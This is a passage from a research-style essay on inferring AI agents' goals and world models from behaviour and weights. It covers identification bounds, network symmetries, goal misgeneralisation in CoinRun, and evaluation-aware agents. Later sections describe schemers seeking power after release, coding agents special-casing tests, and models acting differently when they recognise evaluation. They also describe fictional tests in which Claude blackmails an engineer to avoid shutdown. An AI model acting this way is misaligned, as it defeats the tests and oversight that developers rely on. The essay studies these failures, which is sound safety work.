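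Theorem 1 in the paper covers a shift that fixes some variables at a value z. The observer can rule out d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies low(d) > high(d*), where

low(d) = k·r / (k + m),

high(d) = (k·r + m) / (k + m).

In words, the most utility the agent could expect from d* must be less than the least it could expect from d. The observer calculates k, r and m for each decision from the training data. Among the cases in which the agent took that decision, k is the share that had both the context c and the value z, r is the average utility in that share, and m is the share in which the variables did not have the value z. The data do not show what z would have led to in the cases counted in m, so the formulas set the utility in them to 0 for low(d) and 1 for high(d). If the agent observes nothing before deciding, k + m equals 1 and the formulas reduce to Manski's bounds. When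 no d satisfies the condition, Bellot and colleagues can always construct some grounded world models in which d* is the worse choice and others in which it is not.

### Two treatments and five types of patient

The paper's main example is an AI system that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Z is the patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the patient ends up healthy. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. After training, the system will treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type in training, and which would work alongside the second drug under each of two possible world models.

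| Type | Z in training | Works in training | Works with second drug, model A | Works with second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | only 1 | only 1 | only 1 |
| 2 | 0 | only 1 | neither | only 0 |
| 3 | 0 | only 0 | only 1 | only 0 |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | only 1 | only 0 |

Both models reproduce the training data exactly. Their predictions after the shift are also the same for types 1 and 4, because the second drug does not change Z for those patients, but they differ for the other three types. Under model A, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, so the system chooses treatment 1. Under model B, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent, so it chooses treatment 0.

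The observer can find the full range of expected utility for each treatment without knowing the types. Of the patients who received treatment 1 in training, 40 per cent had Z = 1 and became healthy (types 1 and 4). The other 60 per cent had Z = 0, and treatment 1 might work for anywhere from none to all of them with the second drug. The system's expected utility from treatment 1 is therefore between 0.4 and 1. For treatment 0, 20 per cent had Z = 1 and became healthy (type 4), and the outcome with the second drug is again unknown for the 60 per cent with Z = 0, so the range is 0.2 to 0.8.

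The preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is lowest when treatment 1 does as badly as possible and treatment 0 as well as possible, which gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. It is highest in the opposite case, at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer can rule out neither treatment, but it is narrower than the range of −1 to 1 that was possible before she saw the data.

### What narrows the range

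The range is so wide because only 40 per cent of patients had Z = 1 in training. Let p be this share, and let r₁ and r₀ be the success rates of the two treatments among those patients. The observer can rule out treatment 0 if p·r₁ > p·r₀ + 1 − p, which is the same as

r₁ − r₀ > (1 − p)/p.

Two success rates cannot differ by more than 1, so training results can rule out a treatment only if p is greater than one half. In the example p is 0.4, so no training results could have ruled out either treatment. If p were 0.8, any difference above 0.25 would be enough to rule one out. With the example's success rates of r₁ = 1 and r₀ = 0.5, treatment 1 would then succeed at a rate between 0.8 and 1 and treatment 0 at a rate between 0.4 and 0.6, so the system would choose treatment 1 under every grounded world model. In the corridor, the coin was never on the left in training, so p is 0 and the difference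 can be anything from −1 to 1. Even an observer who knew that the agent's goal was the coin could not rule out a world model in which going right still reaches it.

The bounds widen as the agent observes more about each case. Suppose p is 0.8 and the success rates are as before, but the agent knows that its patient belongs to a group that makes up a tenth of those with Z = 1. Then k is 0.08 and m is 0.2, so low(1) = 0.08/0.28 ≈ 0.29 and high(0) = 0.24/0.28 ≈ 0.86. The agent could again choose treatment 0, because it might expect the second drug to change which patients fall into the group. A language model's context is often a long text that has never occurred before, which would make k almost zero and the bounds almost useless without further assumptions.

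Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the bounds if the agent is grounded in those environments too, and Bellot and colleagues prove that it never widens them. Suppose a shift fixes two unrelated variables. In training, one already had its new value in 40 per cent of cases and the other in 80 per cent, so both had their new values together in only 32 per cent. If the observer also has data from an environment that fixed the first variable at its new value, that share rises to 80 per cent.

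The observer can learn more by testing the agent under the new condition. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains how Richens and Everitt recover a world model from the points at which an agent changes its decision. In the medical example, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients without the second drug and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, a gap of 0.2. Suppose the observer tells the agent that a patient takes the second drug with probability α. If the agent switches to treatment 0 when α passes 1/3, its preference gap Δ with the drug must satisfy (2/3)(0.2) + (1/3)Δ = 0, so Δ = −0.4. Many such tests can reveal the whole causal model that the agent's choices imply, as long as the observer knows its utility.

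Assumptions about causes can narrow the range without new data. If, once the second drug raises Z from 0 to 1, patients would respond to the treatments just as those who already had Z = 1 do, the preference gap is exactly 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But this assumption has to be true in the agent's world model, since the agent's expectations determine its choice.

Less information about the shift widens the range. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about Z has changed but not how, no training data can rule out any decision. Knowing how common each value of Z will be can help a little. For a population of older patients in which 90 per cent have Z = 1, their bounds for those patients are −0.55 and 1. Imperfect grounding also widens the range. When they let the agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total, the range in the main example grew from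 [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.55, 0.88].

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer might also want to know whether an agent expects its decisions to be unfair or harmful. Under one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have had the same utility had she belonged to a different group. Suppose a decision has an average utility of 0.7 for women. The agent's world model could imply any average from 0 to 1 for the same women had they been men, so the fairness gap could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always includes zero and has a width of 1. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour in training that an agent considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them nearly fair. Bellot and colleagues add that behaviour does constrain the agent's beliefs about some other kinds of unfairness, such as the direct effect of group membership when everything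 else stays fixed.

Behaviour reveals somewhat more about harm, which they define as making someone worse off than another decision would have. Treatment 0 works for 40 per cent of patients in training and treatment 1 for 60 per cent. From these two rates alone, the system might expect treatment 1 to harm nobody, if it works for everyone whom treatment 0 would have helped. It might also expect treatment 1 to harm 40 per cent, if the two treatments work for entirely different people. (This range follows from the paper's definition of harm. The general formula printed there is wrong, since it gives the maximum harm when both treatments always work.)

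### When the goal is uncertain too

These ranges all assume that the observer knows the agent's goal but is uncertain about its world model. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned to pursue a proxy Y* instead of Y. If the observer knows nothing about how Y* relates to Y, the preference gap can be anything from −1 to 1.

In the example, she assumes that patients who are healthy by the official measure Y are also healthy by the system's own measure Y* at least 90 per cent of the time. The least the system could expect from treatment 1 is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The most it could expect from treatment 0 is 1, because all the patients who are unhealthy by Y might be healthy by Y*. The lower bound on the preference gap falls from −0.4 to 0.36 − 1 = −0.64, and the upper bound rises from 0.8 to 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82.

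With this assumption alone, the observer can never rule out a decision, whatever the data, even though these bounds look only slightly wider. The highest possible value of every decision is 1, and no other decision is certain to beat that. To rule one out, she would also have to assume that the agent rarely counts a failure on the official measure as a success, and a model with a dangerous hidden goal would violate that assumption.

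Testing the agent in more environments does not remove the problem, because the switching method needs a known utility. Levine points out that many pairings of a goal and a world model fit the same behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot identify both.

### Would such a bound make an agent safe?

If a bound ruled out every dangerous action, a developer could release the agent without knowing which of the remaining actions it would take, or why. Bellot and colleagues regard this as an important safety guarantee. Weak predictability does not provide this guarantee, because it requires ruling out only one action, which might be harmless. The bound would have to rule out every dangerous action in every context the agent might meet, with a margin for error because a real agent may not notice small differences in expected utility. The bounds may also be unreliable for an agent whose actions change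 the situations it faces later, because the underlying causal models have no feedback loops.

We don't know how often bounds would be tight enough to be useful in practice. The paper's examples use imaginary patients, and none of the ranges it computes rules out a treatment. The condition on p suggests that useful bounds will be rare where they matter most, because developers worry mainly about situations that were uncommon in training. Developers can make a situation common by adding it to the training environment, but only if they have thought of it.

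Work on extracting world models from behaviour gives some idea of what is achievable. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that an observer can extract a model of the environment from the choices of any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent succeeds so uniformly, and instead certify one step at a time, such as what happens when the agent tries to open a particular door. They tested this on simulated agents in a world with 20 states. The extracted estimates for certified steps became more accurate as the test goals grew longer, but errors on the other steps stayed large. Certification requires the true probabilities for each step, and the researchers set the agents' goals themselves, so the method checks what an agent knows about its environment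 but does not show what it would pursue on its own.

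## Networks that behave alike but differ inside

Behaviour can reveal more about the inside of some networks than it did about the corridor agent, which made the same choices whether unit 1, unit 2 or both held its goal. That agent had only two possible inputs, coin on the left and coin on the right. A network with continuous inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, produces far more behaviour. Mathematicians have proved that for some of these networks, the complete record of inputs and outputs determines every weight, except for a few kinds of change to the weights that affect no output.

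### Changes that affect no output

Hidden units are the units between a network's input and its output. If two hidden units in the same layer swap positions and keep all their connections, the next layer adds the same numbers in a different order, so its output stays the same. A layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. For a network with several hidden layers, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the number of equivalent arrangements as at least the product of the factorials of the layer sizes.

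Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2x − 1) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. When x = 2, the unit's activation is 3 and it contributes 9. If we multiply the unit's incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the activation becomes 30 but the contribution is still 9. The contribution is also unchanged for every other x and every other positive scaling factor.

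Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have further symmetries. Their attention heads determine which earlier words to take information from by comparing a "query" vector for one word with "key" vectors for others. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that reordering the heads in a layer doesn't change the network's output, and that applying any invertible matrix to a head's queries doesn't change the comparisons if the inverse transpose is applied to its keys.

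These symmetries limit what a claim about location can mean, but some such claims are still meaningful. Swapping units changes their numbers but not their roles, so "the unit with these connections holds the goal" can be true even if "unit 7 holds the goal in every trained copy" is false. Because activations can be rescaled without changing the network's output, a large activation alone doesn't show that a unit is important. The matrix symmetry makes the individual coordinates of a head's queries arbitrary, but the head as a whole could still be where a goal is located.

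### When behaviour determines the weights

The first uniqueness theorems covered networks whose units use tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. In 1992, Hector Sussmann proved one for irreducible networks with a single hidden layer. A network is irreducible if no smaller network of the same kind computes the same function. Two irreducible networks that give the same output for every input can differ only in the order of their hidden units and in sign flips. A sign flip negates all the weights into and out of a unit, along with its threshold (a constant added to its input). This does not change the network's output because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

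Charles Fefferman extended the result to any number of layers. Fefferman and Markel outline the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. The proof treats the input as a complex number, so a tanh unit has poles, points at which its output becomes infinite. The poles of a first-layer unit form an evenly spaced series. Their spacing gives the unit's weight and their position gives its threshold, both up to sign. The poles of a second-layer unit cluster around each first-layer pole, those of a third-layer unit cluster around each second-layer pole, and so on. The number of levels of clustering therefore shows how many layers the network has.

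The theorem needs conditions to exclude networks with real ambiguities. If two hidden units have the same incoming weights and the same threshold, their activations are always equal, so only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the next layer. Outgoing weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each all give the same output. These are the three locations in the corridor. Fefferman therefore required all weights and thresholds to be non-zero, the thresholds within a layer to differ in size, and the ratio of any two weights leaving the same unit not to be a simple fraction. Without some such rule, separate series of poles could look like one, just as the odd and even numbers together form the series of whole numbers.

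Weights chosen at random meet these conditions with probability 1. But Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, point out that practitioners would hardly call such networks typical, because the conditions require nonzero thresholds and a connection between every pair of units in neighbouring layers.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) turned a uniqueness theorem into a working method. The output of a ReLU network is a surface made of flat pieces, with a crease wherever a unit switches on or off. With two inputs, the creases of first-layer units are straight lines. The crease of a unit in a later layer bends where it crosses the crease of a unit in an earlier layer, so the bends show which unit is in the earlier layer.

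The size of the bend reveals the weight between the two units. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and a second-layer unit switches on when

ReLU(y) + w·ReLU(x) − 1 = 0.

Where y is positive, this crease is the horizontal line y = 1 for negative x and the line y = 1 − wx for positive x. An observer who sees its slope change from 0 to −2 knows that w = 2. If the first unit computed ReLU(10x) instead, a weight of 0.2 would produce the same bend because of the scaling symmetry.

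Rolnick and Körding's method finds creases by querying the network at chosen inputs. It recovers all the hidden layers, up to order and scaling, if every crease shows in the output and the creases of every two connected units cross. In their tests on small networks, it very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. No method can recover the weight between one unit and the next if the first is always off when the second is on, because a small change to that weight affects nothing. Unlike Fefferman's exceptions, networks with such extra ambiguities are not vanishingly rare.

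Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, note that Rolnick and Körding's theorem establishes uniqueness only among networks that meet its conditions, so a network outside that class might still compute the same function. They prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings that can be identified from behaviour among all settings of that architecture. ("Most" in their title refers to architectures, not to trained networks.) They also construct networks from which no unit can be removed but whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the output, which shows that irreducibility, the condition Sussmann relied on, is not enough for deep ReLU networks.

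### Architecture as an identifying restriction

An architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each and the pattern of connections between them. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a simple example of why it matters:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Both sides are 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is larger. The network on the left has two hidden layers of one unit each, and the one on the right has a single hidden layer of two units. If someone claimed that a state was in "the second hidden layer", no experiment on behaviour could show whether there was a second hidden layer. (Rolnick and Körding's theorem does not apply here, because the units on the left switch at x = 1 and x = 0, so their creases never cross.)

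Knowing that the network has one hidden layer rules out the left-hand side, just as knowing that buyers ignore the weather ruled out the forged demand curves in the fish market. Koopmans and Reiersol wanted restrictions to come from prior knowledge, and this one does, because a developer knows the architecture she chose for her model.

### Why the theorems do not reach large models

The theorems assume that the observer knows the network's output for every input. Real tests cover a finite number of inputs, and for any such list we can add a ReLU unit with a threshold just too high for any of the tests to reach. The unit stays off in every test, so its outgoing weights could be anything, including weights that would make the agent turn round in some untested situation. Rolnick and Körding can use finitely many queries only because their conditions exclude most such cases, and they acknowledge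 that randomly chosen lines may miss a unit whose crease encloses a small region of inputs. A unit that responds only to a rare trigger could have such a crease.

Large language models also fail the conditions in other ways. Their inputs are words from a fixed list, so a user can't move an input gradually across a crease. Users also often see sampled words instead of exact outputs, and Rolnick and Körding's method fails when outputs are noisy. Redundancy is harder to judge because large models are both deep and wide. In experiments on untrained networks, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, 2023) found that ambiguities beyond reordering and scaling become more likely as networks get deeper and less likely as they get wider.

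A weaker theorem does cover language models. The last layer of such a model turns the text so far into a vector, and the probability of each possible next word depends on how well that vector lines up with a vector for the word. Suppose two models give exactly the same next-word probabilities after every text. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a proof that the models' last-layer vectors are then the same up to an invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch, provided that the vectors do not all lie in a smaller subspace. So if a weighted sum of last-layer activations reveals some information in one model, another weighted sum reveals it in the other. The theorem does not constrain the earlier layers in this way.

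Even this result requires the two models' probabilities to match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have probabilities that are arbitrarily close on average even though no linear map relates their last-layer vectors. In their construction, each word's vector points in a different direction, and the second model uses the same directions but assigns them to different words. When the vectors are long, both models give almost all the probability to the same word, so the rearrangement affects only the tiny probabilities of the other words. Nielsen and colleagues also find that some real image classifiers perform about equally well but have quite different internal vectors.

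An outside investigator who recovered every weight of a model would know only as much as its developer, who still can't say where the model represents its goals. In the corridor, an activation equal to c could be the agent's perception of where the coin is or its decision about where to go. The two always coincide in an agent that steers towards the coin, and the weights have no labels to distinguish them. Several explanations of how a network computes its output may therefore fit, even when the network is fully known.

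### Recovering a vision model from its answers

Researchers who study human vision often face this problem when they compare several neural networks with human judgements and treat the best predictor as the best model of how people represent what they see. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether this procedure identifies the correct model when one of the candidates is correct.

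They used a dataset in which people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. For each of twenty vision models, they fitted a linear transformation of the model's last-layer activations to 4.5 million of these judgements, and adjusted the randomness of the model's choices to match people's. They then simulated answers from one fitted model at a time, fitted all twenty models to those answers from scratch, and checked whether the model that had produced the answers was the best at predicting new ones. The "true model" was therefore always one of the twenty networks, not the human visual system.

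The procedure identified the true model less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand simulated answers, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80 per cent of the time with 4.2 million. Guessing among the twenty models would have been right 5 per cent of the time. The errors were systematic. The procedure repeatedly chose one particular model when others had produced the answers, and four models ranked worse than second, on average, at predicting their own answers. Giving every model the same number of adjustable parameters did not help. Misidentification was more common when the fitting had greatly changed the true model's representation, which suggests that this transformation hides differences between models.

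The result shows that millions of answers can be too few for a standard method, even with only twenty candidates and the right one among them. This is not a failure of identification in Koopmans's sense, because no rival could predict the true model's answers better if the fitting recovered that model's transformation exactly. Less flexible fitting made the true model easier to find, but it also made all the models worse at predicting people. Better questions may help more than extra data. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), a study of how people judge faces, reports that simulations recovered the true model more often with images chosen to make the models disagree than with random ones.

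### Looking for the task in the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue more radically, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that goals have no unique signature inside a network. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and the probes did no better than chance.

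The symmetries offer a less radical explanation. Take a linear network with one hidden unit, whose output is w₂w₁x. Suppose one task is to output a number with the same sign as x, and the other is to output a number with the opposite sign. Networks trained on the first task end up with two positive weights or two negative ones, and those trained on the second end up with one of each. If both versions are equally common, each weight averages about zero for both tasks, and no weighted sum of w₁ and w₂ can separate the two groups of networks, although the product w₁w₂ separates them perfectly because it is positive for the first task and negative for the second. A non-linear probe could learn to use this product, but with ten hidden units it would also have to learn to ignore the order of the units, which has millions of possibilities, from only 1,000 examples. If Rajcic and Søgaard's networks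 had hidden units, their probes faced this difficulty.

A network's weights determine everything it does, so anyone who has them can run the network on points from both tasks and see which it gets right. If the tasks require different answers, the weights must contain the information, and the probes failed to extract it. Otherwise, one network could solve both tasks, and there was no difference to find. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the limits of their probes might explain the result, but think it more likely that networks do not encode goals directly.

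The experiment is good evidence against one method, training a simple probe on the raw weights of many separately trained networks. Most probes instead use the activations of a single network on many inputs, where each unit keeps the same position. The experiment also tests whether a probe can find a task, not a goal, because a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't steer towards anything.

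### Does a goal have a location at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard's wider argument does not depend on the experiment. It concerns the grain of a goal, meaning how finely we should describe it. They imagine a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese, and ask what its goal is. It might want this cheese or any cheese, now or later, or only to stop being hungry. We can add one more condition to any description of the goal and get a slightly different goal, and they see no general way to decide between the two.

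They also doubt that a goal is entirely inside the agent. A mouse might reliably find cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, in which case its surroundings help make cheese its goal. Different systems, or even one system at different times, might pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness means measuring how well a chosen model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

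This is close to the view of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a goal if treating it as having one is a good way to predict what it does. On this view, a goal is a pattern in behaviour. Several descriptions of the pattern can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, and it makes little sense to ask which part of the system contains the goal, just as a football team's style of play is not in any one player. The two networks that computed the same function, one with a single hidden layer and the other with two, would have the same goals, if they had any. Rajcic and Søgaard contrast this with a tradition they trace to the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which an agent's beliefs and desires cause its actions. They argue that researchers who look for goals inside networks are relying on Davidson's view, even though Dennett's has been more influential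 in AI.

However, a state inside a network can be responsible for where the network steers even if the word "goal" is imprecise. People may disagree about whether a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but turning its dial to 25 makes the room warmer, and painting its case doesn't. In the corridor, if unit 1 holds the whole goal value, changing its activation from +1 to −1 makes the agent go left, whatever we call that value. Dennett's view is compatible with this, since it concerns what we mean when we attribute a goal, not what causes the behaviour.

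The problem of grain is mostly about content, and partial identification already describes it. We can answer many questions about the mouse by experiment. For example, we can offer it a different cheese, or cheese that it can eat only later, and each result rules out some descriptions. Other questions, such as whether the mouse wants legal ownership of the cheese, may have no answer because nothing in the mouse depends on the difference. Several descriptions then remain in the identified set whatever experiments we run, but they may all correspond to the same internal state. Similarly, the surroundings of the mouse that looks for something yellow affect whether we should call its goal "cheese", but not which part of its brain makes it turn towards yellow things.

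Changing a goal-relevant state should make the agent steer just as competently towards something else. Causing behaviour is not enough, since blinding the mouse would also stop it from reaching the cheese. Some networks may have no compact state of this kind. If an agent's behaviour comes from many separate habits, each tied to its own situation, redirecting it would mean changing all of them, and Rajcic and Søgaard would be right that its goal has no particular location.

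## What the outcome of training shows

Every developer has some evidence about her network's goal, because the network finished training with a high score. The score rules out many goals, since training would have changed a network that steered towards outcomes that lowered its score. To find out which goals remain possible, researchers have mostly used small video games, where they can move the one object that stayed in place throughout training.

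### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Goal misgeneralisation is when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than the goal its designers rewarded.

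The number of coins an agent collects is poor evidence that it is pursuing them, because an agent that ignores coins will still bump into many. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see.

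In training, the coin, the wall and the right-hand end of the level were all in the same place, so an agent that ignores the coin could be heading for the wall or simply going right. To distinguish these two goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

The same experiment also provides some evidence about where the goal is represented. These agents have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. An investigator who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have concluded that the goal was the wall, although the actor steered right. Finding a value signal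 inside a trained system is not enough to locate its goal, because the signal may not control what the system does.

Small changes to training can have a large effect on what the agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go to it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. A small change had less effect in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner. The agent still relied on the corner when the cheese was placed randomly in a small region around it during training, and stopped doing so only when the region was much larger.

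### The moved coin and the training score

In the corridor, one run with the coin on the left distinguishes the three coin-seeking structures from the three right-going ones. The activations then add up to −1 in the coin-seeking structures and still add up to 1 in the right-going ones. The run doesn't show which of the three locations represents the goal.

Suppose that the coin had been on the left in 2 per cent of training runs. An agent that always went right would fail on those runs and succeed on the rest, scoring 98 per cent. A developer who saw a perfect score over many runs could rule out such an agent, but one who accepted any score above 95 per cent could not.

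*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Given an intended goal and a proxy goal, it calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose more than some amount C of the intended reward there. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and let total reward on a level range from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on the distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this agent. After release, if a share β of situations are distinguishing, the agent can lose more than βC on average.

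The theorem proves only that training can end this way. When the coin was placed randomly in 2 per cent of levels, CoinRun agents mostly learned to seek it, although ignoring it would have lost them very little reward, so training evidently doesn't select at random from all the networks that score well.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show how a developer could make the score more informative. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it earns. In minimax-regret training, an adversary keeps choosing the levels on which the agent's regret is highest. An agent that goes right in the corridor has a regret of 1 when the coin is on the left, so the adversary would keep putting the coin there. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible score on every mixture of levels the adversary could have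 chosen.

The guarantee holds only if the developer can produce the distinguishing levels and her reward is correct on them. It covers only those levels and applies equally to all three coin-seeking structures. In experiments, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than standard training but still produced some agents that pursued the proxy, partly because these methods do not always find a minimax policy.

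### Scores and trajectories

A final score leaves out most of what an agent did to earn it. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, state this in terms of identification. Let M(π) be the score of a policy π, and let φ(π) be a property we care about, such as its strategy. The score does not identify the property if two policies exist with

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B).

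In one example from Cherep and colleagues, two coding agents both make a program pass all its tests. One adds special cases for the test inputs, while the other repairs the general fault. Both score 1, but the difference is clear from their edits. The researchers therefore propose tests based on an agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its observations and actions. Such a test must give different results whenever the property being tested differs.

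Raffin and others compared trained networks with simple oscillators, which repeat a fixed rhythm and use no sensors, at making simulated robots walk. The oscillators were competitive with the networks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the networks did much worse and the oscillators kept working. The original scores did not show that the two kinds of controller relied on different things.

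Trajectories narrow down an agent's goal more than scores do, because scores can usually be calculated from trajectories but not the reverse. An investigator still can't use them to distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions. In the corridor's training runs, the coin-seeking and right-going agents take the same steps, so a complete recording would be no more useful than the score. An investigator can tell the agents apart only by changing the situation, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall.

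### Motivations that training rewards equally

A language model's possible motivations are more varied than "coin" and "right". The behavioural selection model is a way to predict which of them training would favour, based on the fact that training strengthens the computations that led to well-rewarded actions. A motivation is therefore likely to survive training if it leads to such actions.

Take a coding model whose reward depends on passing tests and on the approval of a second model that rates its work. Its actions affect these two results, which determine the reward. The reward determines which motivations gain influence over the released model, and the released model then affects the world. Three kinds of motivation can do equally well in this process:

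- **Fitness-seekers** aim at the reward itself, or at having influence over the released model.
- **Schemers** aim at something that happens after release, such as making one company dominant in ten years' time, and earn reward because they need to be released first.
- **Kludges** are bundles of narrower aims, such as passing tests in one kind of task and pleasing the rater in another, which together produce the rewarded actions.

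If a model is capable and understands its situation, it will behave the same way in training whether it is a schemer, a fitness-seeker or a kludge. After release, a schemer has reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any long-term aim. A fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever earns reward or something like it. A kludge's behaviour depends on its parts and may not be unusual.

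The motivation the developer intended may do worse than all of these. If some of the tests are faulty, a model whose only goal is working software will fail them, but a model whose goal is to pass tests will still pass. A perfect score on faulty tests is therefore evidence that the model does not have the intended goal.

Developers also choose between models using tests outside training. For example, they could credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward would accept, even if it expected the developers to train this tendency away. A schemer that understood the test would refuse in order to be released. The test can therefore expose reward-seekers, but a model that refuses could be a schemer or have the intended motivation.

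Without further assumptions, the behavioural selection model doesn't determine which surviving motivation is most likely. One argument for expecting schemers is that far more long-term aims would lead to scheming than there are ways to be a fitness-seeker. Critics reply that counting possible aims is uninformative unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn. Real training also stops well short of the maximum reward. A model that never tries a way of cheating is never rewarded for it, so the order in which a model tries things can affect its final motivations.

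Another objection is that this account leaves out reflection. A capable AI might think about its own aims and revise them, and this could matter more than anything training selected. Copies of an AI that share a memory might also pass aims to one another after release. If either happens, knowing exactly what training selected would tell us only which goal the AI started with.

In this framework, a "motivation" is a summary of how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. No part of the network has to correspond to it, so these arguments concern the content of a goal and provide no evidence about where the network represents it.

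### Tests that a model can recognise

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalises what passing an evaluation shows. He calls two hypotheses about a model's goals or norms behaviourally equivalent if they are observationally equivalent in Koopmans's sense, with the data limited to what the evaluation records. When different hypotheses about a model's alignment are equivalent in this way, he calls this "normative indistinguishability". His main theorem says that an evaluation covering finitely many interactions cannot identify the true hypothesis if a rival hypothesis agrees with the true one on all of those interactions but differs elsewhere. The proof is short because assuming that such a rival exists assumes most of the conclusion, so the theorem's practical importance depends on whether such a rival is plausible.

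A plausible rival can arise if the model responds to signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro simulated a grid on which agents had to avoid lava, with guardrails visible throughout the evaluation but only half the time afterwards. He wrote one agent that always avoided lava and another that took risky shortcuts when it saw few guardrails. In 100,000 evaluation episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. After the change, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.381 per cent. He also fine-tuned a small language model to follow one policy when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed, which shows that ordinary training can produce such a model.

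A more useful result limits how much behaviour can change between evaluation and deployment. Suppose the two settings are equally likely beforehand, and let I be the information, in nats, that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in. The total variation distance between its actions in the two settings, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, is at most √(2I). For example, if I = 0.005, no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in deployment than in evaluation. If I is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 1 and so does not limit the difference.

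A developer could therefore learn more from an evaluation by making it hard for the model to recognise. But the bound applies to average behaviour, so a model that misbehaves only in response to a signal that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would satisfy a very tight bound, even though that conversation might matter more than the rest.

### Teaching reasons instead of answers

The clearest example in a large language model comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the company's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one test, an AI finds out that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it can blackmail him. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of cases across the three tests.

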